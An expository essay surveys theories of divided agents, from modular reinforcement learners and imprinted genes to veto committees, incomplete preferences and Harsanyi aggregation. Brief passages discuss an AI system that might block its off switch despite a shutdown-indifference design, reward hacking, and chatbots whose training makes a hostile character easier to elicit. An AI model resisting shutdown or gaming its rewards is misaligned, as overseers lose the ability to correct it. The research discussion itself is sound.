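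The result is less clear-cut in a changing environment. Bisin and Iantchev assume that the unitary design uses more energy but can detect smaller changes. The modular design still wins, but only if it is precise enough. In a version of the example where the environment switches every generation, 78 percent of the population has internal conflict, and between 45 and 90 percent of each generation takes an action that isn't the best for its environment. Bisin and Iantchev see this as useful diversification, because some of the population will already suit the next environment or will need fewer mutations to suit it.

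Bisin and Iantchev's example doesn't show much benefit from internal conflict, however. In it, an action suited to one environment yields 1.03 offspring there and about 0.99 in the other, while a compromise yields about 1.01 in both. Over a cycle of two generations, each comes to about 1.019, so a lineage that takes the "wrong" action half the time loses nothing. They prove that no single type takes over the population, but not that the population would grow more slowly if its advisers always agreed.

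The theorem about stable environments also depends heavily on the assumption that every mutation in a unitary system changes its behaviour. A unitary system with some spare connections could presumably also absorb damage without behaving differently. Bisin and Iantchev take their results as support for models such as Shefrin and Thaler's planner and doer, but the resemblance is loose. A planner and a doer disagree because they care about different periods of life, whereas the two advisers have the same job and, in a stable environment, disagree only because at least one of them has gone wrong.

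### One learner for each need

Conflicting parts might also help an agent learn. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), a study from Jonathan Cohen's group at Princeton, tested this with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. It compared agents that had a separate module for each need with agents that treated all their needs as one.

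*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier version of the experiment. A simulated animal lives on a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. Its body has a level for each resource, like blood sugar or water, with a target of 5. Each level starts at 0.5, falls slightly with every step, and rises when the animal is on a square that contains that resource. The animal sees only the squares around it and has a single life of 30,000 steps in which to learn.

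The unified learner gets one reward, for reducing its overall need. The modular learner has four modules, each rewarded for correcting one level. Each module estimates the value of every possible move, and the animal makes the move with the highest total. Suppose the water module values north, east and south at 3, 2 and 0, and the sugar module values them at 0, 2 and 3. The animal goes east, for a total of 4, although neither module ranks east first. The two learners have the same number of adjustable parameters, about 1.1 million.

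Dulberg and colleagues measured how far, on average, the animal's levels were from their targets over the second half of its life. The unified learner did better if it spent longer making random moves at the start, which is the usual way to get such programs to explore. The modular learner matched or beat the best unified learners with almost no random moves. When the animal is short of water, the water module takes it to places the other modules wouldn't have chosen, and those modules learn what is there. An observer would see an animal torn between its needs, but the conflict also makes it explore the grid.

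In another test, Dulberg and colleagues fixed one of the levels at 20 halfway through, far above anything the learners had met before. The modular learner kept the other three levels steady, but in the unified learner they were disrupted and didn't clearly recover. The 2023 study found similar advantages across various environments, and modular agents also coped well as the number of needs grew.

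Some of the unified learner's trouble in the 2022 test probably comes from how Dulberg and colleagues defined its overall need, which was the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of the four gaps. If one level is off by 1 and the rest are right, correcting it reduces the overall need by 1. But if another level is stuck 15 above its target, the overall need is about 225, and correcting the same gap reduces it by only about 0.002. The unified learner then had almost no incentive to correct its other levels. A unified learner that added up four separate needs would have kept that incentive. The formula can't so easily explain why the modular learner explored better.

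These modules come closer to Spurrett's idea of conflict than temperature receptors do. Their goals can call for different moves, and each has some influence over what the animal does. But they don't foresee one another's choices or try to interfere with them. They are also equally patient, so the animal has no reason to reverse its plans the way Constantine and Patience do.

The modular design has its own weakness, because in this kind of training each module estimates a move's value as if that module alone would choose every later move, which is usually false. Dulberg and colleagues acknowledge that their grid is a toy environment, and suggest that a more sophisticated method than addition might combine the modules better.

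*An Arbitration Control for an Ensemble of Diversified DQN variants* (2025) uses several variants of one learner to help an agent take on new tasks without losing old skills. That supports having more than one component, but not components with conflicting goals. *Cooperative and Competitive Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* points out that an agent may hand control to its worst module if rewards are never positive and every module's estimates start at zero, because a rarely used module can then look better than one with realistic estimates.

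### Genes from two parents

All the parts described so far do well only if the whole does, but this isn't quite true of the genes in one body. Biologists use a gene's "interests" as shorthand for whatever would leave more copies of it in later generations, and these interests can depend on which parent the gene came from.

According to a well-known story, the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane claimed that he would give his life for more than two brothers or more than eight cousins. Haig asks whether Haldane should have done the same for three half-brothers who shared only his mother. Each half-brother has a one in four chance of carrying a gene picked at random from Haldane, so Haldane's death would lose one copy of the gene and save an average of three-quarters of a copy. But each has a one in two chance of carrying a gene that Haldane got from his mother, so his death would save an average of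 one and a half copies of that gene, and none of a gene he got from his father.

This matters only if a gene's effects can depend on which parent it came from, which genomic imprinting makes possible. Eggs and sperm carry different chemical marks on some genes, and these marks affect how active the genes are in the offspring. Haig (2008), in *Kinship Asymmetries and the Divided Self*, explains that imprinting evolves when an action benefits the genes from one parent and harms those from the other.

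The clearest example is the growth of a mouse embryo. A large embryo takes more from its mother, which may leave less for her later young. They will carry some of her genes, but none from this embryo's father if she mates with another male. Selection therefore favours faster growth when it acts on genes from the father, and slower growth when it acts on genes from the mother.

Two mouse genes fit this prediction well. Igf2 is active when inherited from the father and makes a growth factor. Igf2r is active when inherited from the mother and makes a receptor that breaks the growth factor down. Mice without an active copy of Igf2 are small, and mice with two active copies are large. Normally the two genes' effects largely cancel out, so the embryo uses resources to make the growth factor and then to destroy it.

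Some biologists have suggested that the same thing happens in the mind. W. D. Hamilton thought conflict between genes might explain why people sometimes feel a "civil war" within themselves. Robert Trivers said that we "literally have a paternal self and a maternal self". Many imprinted genes are active in the brain. When researchers built mouse embryos from a mixture of cells, the cells with only paternal genes contributed more to the hypothalamus, which helps control basic drives, and the cells with only maternal genes contributed more to the cortex. Haig has speculated that this division might correspond roughly to passion and reason.

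Spurrett doesn't think conflict between genes predicts inconsistent behaviour. Suppose paternal genes make a baby cry more and maternal genes make it cry less. The baby will still have one overall tendency to cry, just as a mouse has one body size. That tendency may not best serve the genes as a whole, but that doesn't make it inconsistent. Spurrett does allow that if a brain already has partly separate systems, imprinted genes could change the balance between them.

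The evidence from human behaviour is hard to interpret. Babies with Prader-Willi syndrome, who lack the activity of certain paternal genes, suck poorly and cry weakly, as the theory predicts. But people with the syndrome are much better at jigsaw puzzles than the general population, and Haig acknowledges that nobody knows which psychological trait selection was acting on. *Coadaptation and Conflict, Misconception and Muddle* notes that, in theory, imprinting can also evolve without conflicting interests, because offspring benefit from matching one parent or from not matching one.

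The rest of the genome may also suppress the conflict. *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes* (Scott and West, 2019) models selfish genes that change an individual's behaviour in ways that increase the genes' own transmission. The more such a gene affects the individual, the stronger the selection for genes that suppress it. Selection also favours selfish genes with larger effects, which makes suppression more likely. Scott and West conclude that the majority of the genome usually prevails over a few selfish genes, and that genetic conflict will often have a negligible effect on the individual.

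If such suppression applies to imprinting, it should keep the effects on behaviour small, because imprinted genes are a minority (estimates for humans mostly fall between 100 and 1,000). But suppression doesn't always work. *Ancient gene drives* describes selfish genes that have remained at stable frequencies in wild populations, perhaps for hundreds of thousands of years. Two opposed genes can also keep cancelling each other out, as they do in the mouse embryo, which is somewhat wasteful but has little visible effect on the animal.

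### Could inconsistency stop an agent from cheating itself?

A more speculative idea is that inconsistent preferences keep an agent from deceiving itself. An agent knows the world only through its perceptions, so it can satisfy some goals by changing what it perceives. A runner who wants to think of herself as fast could stop timing her runs. This is a form of reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the measure of a goal without achieving the goal. But if she also wants to keep up with a friend on Sundays, and sometimes acts on that goal instead, she'll have to train, which will make her faster.

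*Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict*, a follow-up post from 2026, develops this conjecture by treating preferences as competing for a person's attention. Its example is Bob, a vegan who also wants to be a good family member and whose relatives cook chicken for Christmas dinner. The preference he doesn't satisfy stays on his mind as guilt. If he eats the chicken, he may donate to an animal charity afterwards, and if he refuses it, he may try to be especially kind to his family.

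The post suggests some tools for modelling this but doesn't yet have a model, and it reports no experiments. It also withdraws the original argument's claim that active inference can't explain how preferences change, because some versions of the theory can. Active inference is a theory in which agents act to make their observations match their expectations.

Readers also objected that people cheat themselves all the time. The writer agreed, and said the real question was why they don't do it to the point of death. Another objection was that people may care about reality and not only about how things seem to them, in which case they don't need inconsistent preferences to protect them. A comment on the follow-up suggested that such conflicts might not last. After a night of drinking, a person's wish to be productive gives her a reason to prevent the next party, but her wish for immediate fun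 gives her no reason to resist that plan. In theory the longer-sighted motive should win, though many people keep partying for years.

The conjecture also needs to explain why the preferences have to be inconsistent. The runner trains because she has two measures of success and can't easily fake both. An agent that always added the two measures together would be equally protected against faking success, and its preferences would never have to change.

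## Must an agent that cannot be exploited have a single set of goals?

Alex paid three dollars to get his own computer back, and Mira paid £150 to return to the flat she started in. Agents that lose resources like this should do badly against agents that don't, so competition and natural selection ought to favour agents that nobody can exploit. Many economists and AI researchers have also concluded that such agents must behave as if they had a single utility function. If so, an observer should see signs of inner conflict only in agents that haven't faced much competition.

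### A committee that refuses to trade

John Wentworth disputed that last step in *Why Subagents?* (2019). His example is a committee of two that shares a pizza and changes it only if both agree. One member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and neither cares about the other's topping.

| | Pepperoni member | Mushroom member |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
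| Both toppings | 1 | 1 |

The committee will swap a plain pizza for any of the others, and will swap a pizza with one topping for a pizza with both. But it won't swap pepperoni for mushroom, because the pepperoni member vetoes it, and it won't swap mushroom for pepperoni either.

An observer would probably call the committee stubborn. It turns down mushroom one week and pepperoni the next, so it can't prefer either to the other. It doesn't act as if they were equally good either, since an indifferent agent would swap one for the other whenever the swap was free. The observer might conclude that the committee dislikes change, although neither member does. Nobody can exploit the committee. Every swap it accepts helps one member and harms neither, so no series of swaps can lead it back to where it started.

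Wentworth shows that a committee with vetoes can represent any preferences over a finite number of options, as long as they contain no cycles. For example, suppose Kay prefers a seven-day holiday to a six-day one but can't rank a painting course against either. We can represent her with one part that ranks the course first, then seven days, then six, and another that ranks seven days first, then six, then the course. The two parts agree only that seven days are better than six. The same method works for longer lists. For each pair of options the agent leaves unranked, we include one part that ranks them one way and one that ranks them the other way, and every part keeps the preferences the agent does have.

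The smallest number of parts needed to represent the preferences is their order dimension, an idea that the mathematicians Ben Dushnik and Edwin Miller introduced in 1941. The dimension is one for a complete ranking, and two for Kay's preferences and for the pizza committee's.

This construction may prove too much, because it used nothing about Kay except her choices. Some readers objected that people who talk about the parts of a mind usually mean more than a gap in its preferences. Wentworth replied that the result does exclude a lot, since no committee of this kind can choose in circles. That is true, but it tells us little about Kay's mind. The gap in her preferences may exist only because she doesn't know enough about painting courses.

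Another objection was that the veto explains most of the coalition's behaviour. If the mushroom member could also strip the topping off any pizza without mushrooms, the same two members would turn a pepperoni pizza into a plain one, which would look like spite. Wentworth suggests that human brains contain several optimisers that negotiate, but his theorem gives no evidence for that, since it shows only that such a coalition could produce the choices we see.

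### Choices that depend on the past

The veto model can also describe agents whose preferences depend on how they reached their current state. Wentworth imagines a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. The contradiction disappears if we treat "New York via Washington" and "New York via Philadelphia" as two different states that look the same from outside. Wentworth uses the term "hidden state" for anything inside an agent that changes with its choices and an observer can't see.

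In a market, the hidden state is who owns what. In an example adapted from Nate Soares (2023), *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, Alice and Bob trade peppers and mushrooms. With p peppers and m mushrooms, Alice's satisfaction is p × √m and Bob's is √p × m, so Alice cares more about peppers and Bob about mushrooms. At a price of three peppers per mushroom, Alice doesn't want to trade when she has six peppers for every mushroom, and Bob doesn't when he has one and a half.

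An outsider now offers the market 60,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms.

- If Alice owns nearly everything, with 120,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, the deal multiplies her peppers by 1.5 and halves her mushrooms. Her satisfaction changes by a factor of 1.5 × √0.5, or about 1.06, so she accepts.
- If Bob owns nearly everything, with 30,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, the deal triples his peppers and halves his mushrooms. His satisfaction changes by a factor of √3 × 0.5, or about 0.87, so he refuses.

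The price is the same in both cases, so an observer who saw only prices would think the market's preferences had changed. Economists say such a market has no representative agent, meaning that no single imaginary consumer would make all the same choices.

### Contracts that fill the gaps

Soares's dialogue also contains the argument that later changed Wentworth's mind, which is that an agent nobody can exploit may still pass up guaranteed gains. Suppose the market gets two offers. In the first, Alice loses one pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms. In the second, Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second. But if they had accepted both, and Alice had then given Bob a pepper, each would have had one more pepper than before.

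Soares expects that clever traders who wanted more peppers would find a way to get them. They might not need to pay each other. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether the market is offered a deal that gives Alice a million dollars and costs Bob one dollar, or a deal that does the reverse. If they agree beforehand to accept either deal, both are far richer on average.

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell turned this into an argument that a committee with gaps in its preferences has a reason to fill them. In their example, John and David share a pizza, each has a veto, and they value the toppings as follows:

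| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. If they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John vetoes the swap. If they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David vetoes it. Yet the two swaps together would take them from mushroom to pepperoni, which both would like.

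So before any offers arrive, John promises not to veto swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David promises not to veto swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. Whether both gain depends on how often each offer comes up. Suppose they get one offer on each of 100 evenings, starting with mushroom on 50 of them and anchovy on the other 50. A fifth of the offers are for anchovy and the rest for pepperoni.

| | Evenings with mushroom | With pepperoni | With anchovy | David's total | John's total |
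|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No promises | 10 | 40 | 50 | 240 | 190 |
| Both promises always bind | 0 | 80 | 20 | 220 | 260 |
| David's promise binds with a chance of 1 in 4 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 250 | 200 |

If both promises always bind, David loses, because the committee gives up anchovy too often. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a lottery, held when the two men sign the contract, that decides whether each promise binds. If David's promise has a one in four chance of binding, the average number of anchovy evenings stays at 50. The only change is that ten mushroom evenings become pepperoni evenings, so both men are better off on average.

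Wentworth and Lorell argue that some contract like this will help whenever an agent prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either of them. Kay is in this position, but the original pizza committee isn't, because pepperoni and mushroom are the only toppings it can't rank against each other. We can give those two the same utility and assume the committee doesn't bother to swap equally good pizzas. In general, if preferences have no cycles and no gaps like Kay's, a utility function can represent them. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that the parts of a coalition have an incentive to keep making contracts until the whole behaves like a single utility maximiser. If the lottery binds both John and David, for instance, an observer will see one consistent ranking (sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese) and no sign of their disagreement.

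The argument is informal, and Wentworth and Lorell list several weak points. The members in their model think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. The members also have to agree about which offers are likely, and bargaining can break down. Contracts seem harder still for a person's successive selves, which may never be present together. The argument does imply that if a financial market has no representative agent, someone could earn a fee by arranging the missing contracts.

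### Can an agent keep its gaps?

An agent may be able to avoid losses without filling the gaps in its preferences. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) pointed out that the theorems people cite on this subject don't prove what people think they prove. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proves that we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions, including completeness. It doesn't show that an agent with incomplete preferences will lose anything.

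That conclusion needs a money-pump argument to show that such an agent could lose out as Alex and Mira did. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson requires the agent to know in advance which choices it will face.

The usual money pump for incomplete preferences would work on Kay like this. She has booked the seven-day holiday. A travel agent offers her the painting course instead, and she may accept, since she doesn't prefer the holiday. The travel agent then offers her the six-day holiday in place of the course, and she may accept that too, which would leave her with one day less than she booked and nothing in return.

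But her preferences don't force her to accept either offer. Thornley suggests that she never choose anything worse than an option she has already turned down. After giving up the seven-day holiday, she would refuse the six-day one. He shows that this policy never requires her to act against her preferences, as long as her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming and she can think ahead.

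The policy would make Kay harder for an observer to understand. She refuses to swap the course for six days at the beach, though she might have accepted if nobody had ever offered her seven. Some philosophers think it irrational to let a choice depend on options that are no longer available, but doing so protects her from loss.

Doody, in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, is less optimistic about incomplete preferences. He argues that any plausible decision theory will violate transitivity if it allows incomplete preferences and also holds that an agent shouldn't prefer one option to another that never does worse. Violating transitivity would open the agent to money pumps again. If Doody is right, one of the assumptions behind Thornley's policy is hard to keep.

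Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) extends Thornley's defence to uncertain situations. Petersen's agent compares whole plans instead of single trades. At each point it picks any plan it finds acceptable, unless a plan available earlier was strictly better. Petersen proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Wentworth and Lorell's committee passes up gains because it considers each offer by itself and keeps what it has whenever its members disagree. An agent with gaps in its preferences doesn't have to do either of these things.

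In a discussion of Petersen's article, Wentworth objected that once the agent has picked a plan, it acts as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan. Petersen's article answers this with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water. The mule sets off towards the hay, and anyone watching can soon predict where it will end up. But this doesn't mean that the mule prefers hay, because it could just as well have gone to the water.

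This matters for AI safety because Thornley proposes building AI systems that have no preference about when people shut them down, so that they have no reason to resist. Wentworth worries that such a system might pick a plan that includes blocking the off switch, even though it could have picked another. Petersen replies that Thornley's proposal contains further requirements to prevent this.

Given this dispute, an observer usually can't tell from a single run of choices whether an agent's preferences have gaps. The observer would have to put the mule back between the hay and the water several times, and even then, varied choices could mean that the mule is indifferent. Thornley would make one option slightly better, as the extra day of holiday did for Kay, because an indifferent mule would then always choose that option.

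### Harsanyi's weighted sum

If the parts do agree on a single utility function, what will it look like? John Harsanyi answered this in 1955. Suppose that each part ranks gambles by their expected utility, that the coalition does too, and that they all agree on the probabilities. Suppose also that the coalition is indifferent between two gambles whenever every part is. Harsanyi proved that the coalition's utility must then be a weighted sum of the parts' utilities:

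U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ (plus a constant, which makes no difference to any choice)

If the coalition also prefers whatever all the parts prefer, it can't give every part a weight of zero or less.

A graph for an agent with two parts shows why efficiency leads to the same conclusion. We can plot each option by the utility it gives each part. Gambles between two options lie on the straight line between them, so the options and gambles together fill a region with no dents. A Pareto efficient choice lies on the region's upper right edge. Through any point on that edge, we can draw a straight line that touches the region without cutting into it. The line's slope gives the weights for which that choice has the highest weighted sum of the two parts' utilities.

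A coalition whose parts share the same beliefs and keep fixed weights looks exactly like a single utility maximiser. If one part of Mira cares about rent, with a weight of 0.6, and another cares about space, with a weight of 0.4, she will make the same choices as an undivided person who cares about both with those same weights.

### Ten cakes for two people

The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks weighted sums are too inflexible to describe real coalitions. In his example, Alice and Bob each value cakes in proportion to how many they get. Say there are ten cakes, and the weights are 0.51 for Alice and 0.49 for Bob. Giving Alice every cake scores 5.1, an even split scores 5 and giving Bob every cake scores 4.9, so Alice gets them all. If we reverse the weights, Bob gets them all. If the weights are equal, the coalition doesn't care who gets the cakes, and a tiny bribe could persuade it to give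 all ten to either of them.

Alice and Bob might prefer to toss a coin for the cakes. But a coalition that considers the toss better than giving the cakes to Alice or to Bob violates independence, another of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions. (It differs from the independence of irrelevant alternatives.) Under this condition, an agent that prefers X to Y should also prefer a gamble that might yield X to the same gamble with Y in X's place. In the usual theory, replacing an outcome with an equally good one therefore can't change a gamble's value. Suppose the coalition considers "Alice gets the cakes" and "Bob gets the cakes" equally good. If we replace Alice's win with a second win for Bob, the coin toss becomes a certainty that Bob gets the cakes. The toss must then be as good as that certainty, so the coalition can't prefer it for being fairer.

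The economist Peter Diamond raised this objection to Harsanyi's theorem in 1967. More recently, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant has argued that the result of bargaining between agents needn't obey the independence axiom. *Coalitional agency* (Ngo, 2024) cites Garrabrant's work as a significant influence.

The cake example depends heavily on the assumption that the tenth cake is worth as much as the first. If Alice and Bob's enjoyment instead rises with the square root of the number of cakes, equal weights give them five each, and weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give them about 6.9 and 3.1. A reader pointed out that people who value cakes in proportion to their number don't mind gambling with them. Before Alice and Bob know whose cakes will be cheaper to make, both could gain on average by agreeing to give every cake to the person whose cakes are cheaper.

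Ngo accepted these points, but said that the deal would fail under less ideal conditions. Alice and Bob would each have a reason to lie while bargaining, and whoever learned that no more cake was coming would have a reason to break the agreement. His stronger objection is therefore about trust. Harsanyi's theorem describes what a coalition would maximise if its parts were honest and kept their promises, but it doesn't explain why they would.

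### Markets, auctions and votes

Ngo calls his alternative coalitional agency. He suggests that an agent's parts should bargain over how to make decisions, and should pick procedures that each part does best by following honestly. The simplest example is "I cut, you choose". If Alice cuts a cake and Bob picks first, Alice has a reason to cut evenly and neither has to trust the other. Ngo proposes three procedures for more complicated agents.

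Prediction markets would combine the parts' beliefs. Suppose a coalition averages its parts' forecasts, and one part thinks a plan has a 70 percent chance of working while another thinks it has 30. The first part can raise the average from 50 percent to 65 by claiming to be certain. In a prediction market, it would buy contracts that pay £1 if the plan works. It would expect to profit by buying at less than 70 pence, but to lose money if it pushed the price higher.

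The agent's parts would bid in auctions for the right to carry out a plan and collect the reward. A part that expects a reward of 8 has no reason to bid more than 8, even if it would otherwise exaggerate the plan's merits.

The parts would vote on which values the coalition uses to judge its plans, because no later facts could be used to reward a part for having the right values. Ngo favours a random ballot, in which a part with 30 percent of the votes has a 30 percent chance of getting its favourite option. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply, because the outcome is random. A random ballot also encourages compromise. Suppose two parts with half the votes each value their own favourite at 10 and the other's at 0, and both value a third option at 6. If each votes for its favourite, each expects 5, so both do better by agreeing to vote for the third. But a part might also start from an extreme position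 to win larger concessions.

Ngo conjectures that if utility-maximising parts bargained over how to make decisions, they would often settle on something like this combination, but nobody has proved it. It also isn't clear why the parts would keep their agreements when nobody outside can enforce them. In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo hopes that an agent might learn to keep its past selves' promises so that its future selves will keep its own, but he calls the whole idea speculative. He also assumes that parts understand their situation well enough to protect their own interests, which he admits is less plausible for simple parts than for something like a whole worldview.

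Coalitions of this kind can't be necessary for all capable agents. A chess program that searches through possible moves and scores positions with a fixed formula plays well without any bargaining parts. Ngo answered a similar criticism by saying that such agents use only simple, fixed concepts, while agents in the real world have to form new ones.

### When the parts expect different weather

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the parts agree about the probabilities. In his 2017 work on what he called negotiable reinforcement learning, the AI researcher Andrew Critch showed that if the parts disagree, an efficient coalition has to change their weights after each observation. It multiplies each part's weight by the probability that the part had given to that observation.

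Suppose a woman has ten free hours on Sunday. One part of her wants to write and another wants to run, and each values every hour it gets equally. The two parts have equal weights but disagree about the chance of rain on Saturday. The writing part puts it at 0.8 and the running part at 0.2.

They could divide Sunday equally and get five hours each. But both would prefer a bet in which the writing part gets all of Sunday if it rains on Saturday, and the running part gets all of it if Saturday is dry. Each then expects 0.8 × 10 = 8 hours.

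The calculation behind the new weights is short. The coalition wants the highest total of half the writing part's expected utility and half the running part's, with each expectation based on that part's own forecast. If W and R are the utilities the two parts get on Sunday, rain and dry weather contribute the following amounts to the total:

- Rain: 0.5 × 0.8 × W + 0.5 × 0.2 × R = 0.4W + 0.1R
- Dry weather: 0.5 × 0.2 × W + 0.5 × 0.8 × R = 0.1W + 0.4R

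After rain, the best choice is therefore the one a coalition with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would make. If the next Saturday is also wet and each part made the same forecast as before, the weights become 0.64 and 0.04, or about 94 percent for the writing part and 6 percent for the running part. If the parts had agreed about the weather, both weights would have been multiplied by the same number and their ratio would not have changed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

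The woman is carrying out a plan that both parts agreed to, and neither part's goals have changed. To an observer, though, she would seem to have cared equally about writing and running, then lost interest in running because it had rained the day before, even if the roads were dry again. Millner and Heal's household has to shift its weights in a similar way to keep to its plans, but the cause there is a difference in patience rather than beliefs.

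The bet may benefit the parts only according to their own forecasts. If it rains on half of all Saturdays, each part gets an average of five hours a week, the same as from an equal split. If both parts would rather have a steady five hours than a gamble with the same average, betting leaves them worse off. The agreement is also hard to enforce, because by Sunday the losing part has nothing to gain from keeping it.

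### Coalitions inside a neural network

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, ask when every part of a neural network could gain by joining a coalition. They are thinking of language models, the networks behind chatbots, which give a probability to each possible next word. In their theory, each part is also a set of probabilities, and it favours the outcomes to which it gives high probability.

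The coalition multiplies the parts' probabilities together, after raising each to the power of that part's weight:

P(outcome) = P₁(outcome)^β₁ × P₂(outcome)^β₂ × … ÷ Z

The weights β add up to one, and Z is the number that makes the final probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum, so the formula resembles Harsanyi's, with log probability as the utility. Lee and colleagues chose the logarithm because the usual training rewards these networks for giving the right word a high log probability. A part gains from the coalition if it assigns a higher average log probability to the outcomes the coalition produces than to those it would produce alone.

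Here is a small example with equal weights, in which two parts both strongly favour water but disagree about tea and coffee.

| | Tea | Coffee | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| First part | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Second part | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| Coalition | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.918 |

Multiplying the probabilities lowers the combined probability of tea and coffee, because one part opposes each, and raises the probability of water. Each part scores −0.360 in the coalition, compared with −0.375 alone, so both gain.

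If the coalition averaged the probabilities, each part would score −0.417, which is worse than acting alone. Lee and colleagues prove that averaging can never make one part better off without making another worse off. They point out that averaging amounts to picking a part at random and letting it decide. Ngo's random ballot works much the same way, so by this measure its benefits would have to come from the bargaining before the vote.

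The parts also can't all gain when there are only two possible outcomes. Suppose two parts give different probabilities to "yes". The coalition's figure will lie between theirs. A part gains only if the coalition gives a higher probability than it does to the outcome it already thinks more likely. The part with the higher figure for "yes" can therefore gain only if that figure is below one half, and the part with the lower figure can gain only if its figure is above one half, which can't both be true.

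With three or more outcomes, every part can gain, but this isn't guaranteed. Some sets of parts are so incompatible that at least one loses whatever the weights are. A part that gains may itself be a coalition in which some parts lose.

Lee and colleagues apply the theory to the puzzling observation that training a chatbot to be helpful can make it easier to bring out a hostile character. They call the helpful character Luigi and its opposite Waluigi. Suppose training gives Luigi more weight but has to leave the network's overall behaviour almost the same. Something must then cancel Luigi's extra influence. If the other parts that agree with Luigi keep their weights, some part that opposes it must gain weight. This would not happen if training were free to change the network's behaviour more.

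The theory doesn't determine which parts a network has, because any set of positive probabilities over outcomes can be produced by combining any number of different parts. Lee and colleagues therefore use "Luigi" and "Waluigi" as names for components of their mathematical model, and don't claim that either corresponds to a particular circuit in a real network.

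## Can any behaviour be explained by adding enough selves?

Lee and colleagues can produce any set of probabilities by combining any number of parts. Ordinary choices can be explained in the same way, so if an observer may add as many selves as she likes, no behaviour can count against her claim that an agent is divided. Economists have worked out how many selves are needed to explain a given set of choices, and what an explanation must specify before any choice could refute it.

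### A ranking for every menu

In Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's 1957 book *Games and Decisions*, a diner picks chicken when a restaurant offers only steak and chicken, but picks steak when the menu also has frog's legs. His choice between steak and chicken changes when a dish he doesn't pick is added. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, so no single ranking of the dishes fits his choices.

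*Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) uses several rankings to explain choices that no single ranking can. A set of rankings explains an agent's choices if, for every menu, at least one ranking puts the chosen option above everything else on that menu. For example, a diner who chooses steak over chicken when frog's legs are on the menu, but chicken over steak when they aren't, needs two rankings, one for each kind of menu.

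Suppose a diner orders chicken when the menu offers only chicken and steak, but orders steak when the menu also includes frog's legs. The economist Amartya Sen suggested that people can learn from what a menu offers. If the diner thinks that a kitchen able to cook frog's legs can be trusted with a steak, he has only one goal, a good dinner, and an observer would be wrong to conclude that one part of him wants steak and another wants chicken.

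An observer can explain any pattern of choices among N options with at most N − 1 rankings, and the proof gives a method for constructing them.

1. Take any option that the agent doesn't choose when everything is available, and call it b.
2. For each of the other N − 1 options, write a ranking with that option first and b second. The order of the rest doesn't matter.
3. If the agent chooses something other than b from a menu, the ranking with that option first explains the choice.
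4. If the agent chooses b, the menu can't be the full one, so at least one option is missing from it. The ranking with the missing option first has b second, which makes b the best option available.

For the diner, b can be chicken. The recipe then gives him one ranking of steak, chicken, frog's legs and another of frog's legs, chicken, steak. On the second ranking, he orders chicken from the short menu because his favourite dish, frog's legs, isn't on it. This is absurd, since he turns down frog's legs when he can have them. The explanation still fits his choices because the observer decides after each choice which ranking was in control. Alcantud, Cantone and colleagues (2023) note in *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by pluralist ballots* that the method has no explicit link between menus and rankings.

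With three dishes, there are 24 possible patterns of choice across all the menus. Only six of them fit a single ranking, but two rankings are enough to explain any of the 24. With four dishes, there are 20,736 patterns. Only 24 of those fit a single ranking, but three rankings are enough to explain any pattern.

Kalai and colleagues also prove that almost all patterns need the full N − 1 rankings when N is large. Suppose N − 2 were enough. We can assume each ranking has a different option at the top. (If two rankings share a top option, we can move it to the bottom of one, and the other will still explain every choice of it.) Then at least two options, say soup and salad, are not at the top of any ranking. One of them, say soup, is above the other in at most half of the rankings.

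Some menus contain soup, salad and the top option of every ranking that puts soup above salad. No ranking can explain a choice of soup from such a menu, because each ranking puts either salad or its own top option above soup. So N − 2 rankings are enough only if the agent never chooses soup from any of these menus. The minimum number of these menus doubles with every two options we add, and an agent choosing at random is very unlikely to avoid soup on all of them. With 20 options there are at least 512 such menus, and by Kalai and colleagues' formula fewer than 0.2 percent of all choice patterns need fewer than 19 rankings.

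Real agents don't choose at random, so it would be informative to find that two or three rankings explain a long record of choices. Kalai and colleagues therefore suggest looking for the smallest number of rankings that works. But Apesteguia and Ballester (2007), in *On the Complexity of Rationalizing Behavior*, show that finding this number is NP-complete if an observer has seen choices from only some of the menus, so no known method is fast in every case.

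### What the smallest number misses

Sen describes a guest at a college tea party who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. Suppose there are four slices, A to D, from largest to smallest. No single ranking fits his choices, because he takes B when A is there and C when B is the largest slice left. The smallest explanation has two rankings:

- B, A, D, C
- C, D, A, B

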